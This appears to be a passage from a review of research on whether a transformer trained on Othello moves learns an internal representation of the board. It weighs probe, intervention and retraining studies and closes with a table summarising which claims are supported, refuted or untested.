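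In the newest study, *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes on the network's activations that distinguish legal from illegal moves. The probes also separate illegal moves into moves to occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that only the other player could make. The study leaves interventions on these directions to future work, so the causal question remains open here too. Cao and colleagues also measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves, which rises during the game to 7.1 per cent at move 58. Li and colleagues counted only the top prediction, so their figure of 0.01 per cent does not reflect this rise.

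### Does the board help with anything else?

Someone who understood the board could use it to learn a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether trained networks do this. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, retrained a network on a small number of labelled games, and examined its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that uses the board to learn should give the same prediction for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often different predictions for different boards. Each property has a score, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

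Training their transformer on Othello first did not change its score for treating the same board alike (0.70), but lowered its score for telling different boards apart from 0.84 to 0.62. The networks were especially likely to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves. They also retrained a different type of network, called Mamba, to output the board itself. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. They conclude that such networks recover "enough of" the board to find legal moves.

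This result doesn't necessarily contradict the near-perfect probes. Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks, whose top predictions were legal only about 90 per cent of the time, so those networks may have encoded the board less accurately than the one Nanda and colleagues studied. Their test is also more sensitive to other information in the activations. Two games can reach the same board by different moves, and the activations also encode the latest move and the discs it flipped, so a retrained network can use those differences even if the board is perfectly readable. The low scores are good evidence that these networks don't generalise by board, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse them, but they don't show that the board is absent or that it plays no part in predicting moves.

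Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reached a more favourable conclusion after training seven language models on Othello. They found that a linear map could match one model's final-layer activations to another's very closely. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes, but it seems weaker, because the final layer is where each model computes its next move, and two models could match there just because both represent the legal moves. When trained on all the random games, the models made illegal predictions less than 0.1 per cent of the time when predicting one move ahead, but 2.8 to 6.2 per cent of the time when they had to produce two moves. A model with an exact board and the full rules should have done better on the second test.

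The result also depends on the training games. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Vafa and others tested the network trained on championship games. It would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it mostly produced invalid games. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Cao and colleagues infer that a network can make almost only legal moves, and a probe can decode the board from it almost perfectly, while the network relies on memorised statistics. The championship network isn't a good example of that, since 5 per cent of its top moves were illegal and the best non-linear probe misread 9 per cent of its squares. But it does show that the claim about the board shouldn't be extended to every network trained on Othello.

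### The completed record

Unless a row says otherwise, the record concerns the network that Li and colleagues trained on random games.

| Item | Claim | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Each square is black, white or empty, in linear form | Refuted | Linear probes reach only about 75–80% |
| Variable | Each square is mine, yours or empty, in linear form | Supported | Linear probes reach 99.6% |
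| Inputs | The claim holds for random legal games | Supported | Probes and edits on new games |
| Inputs | It holds equally for a network trained on championship games | Refuted | Different moves predicted for the same board |
| Site | The vector at the latest move carries the whole board from the middle layers on | Supported | At least 99% accuracy, but lower late in the game |
| Readers | A linear reader is enough | Supported | The same probes |
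| Intervention | Changing a square at this site changes the predicted moves to fit | Supported | Errors fall from 2.72 to 0.10 |
| Algorithm | The network always completes the board before the moves | Refuted | Legal moves often come first late in the game |
| Algorithm | One compact procedure builds the board | Untested | Only fragments of the procedure are known |
| New tasks | Retraining this network would make use of the board | Untested | Similar networks did poorly |

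The evidence supports the common summary that the network learns an internal representation of the board, with a qualification about the training games. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes this representation as covering the full board. Probes can decode it, and editing it reliably affects later moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes the network as maintaining an internal representation of the board.

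Stronger summaries claim more than the evidence supports. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says that the network learns a hidden model of both the board and the rules. There is good evidence for the model of the board. For the rules, researchers have found neurons for particular patterns and a readable signal for whether a move is legal, but no model that holds across the whole board. Singh and colleagues say that the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict moves, which describes the early game well but is too simple for the end of the game.

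The opposite summary, that the network has only a bag of heuristics and no model of the world, is also wrong, because many of those heuristics use information about the board. An accurate one-sentence summary would be: "In a transformer trained on random legal games of Othello, a linear probe can recover from the activations at the latest move whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's, and changing that information for one square changes the predicted moves to match."
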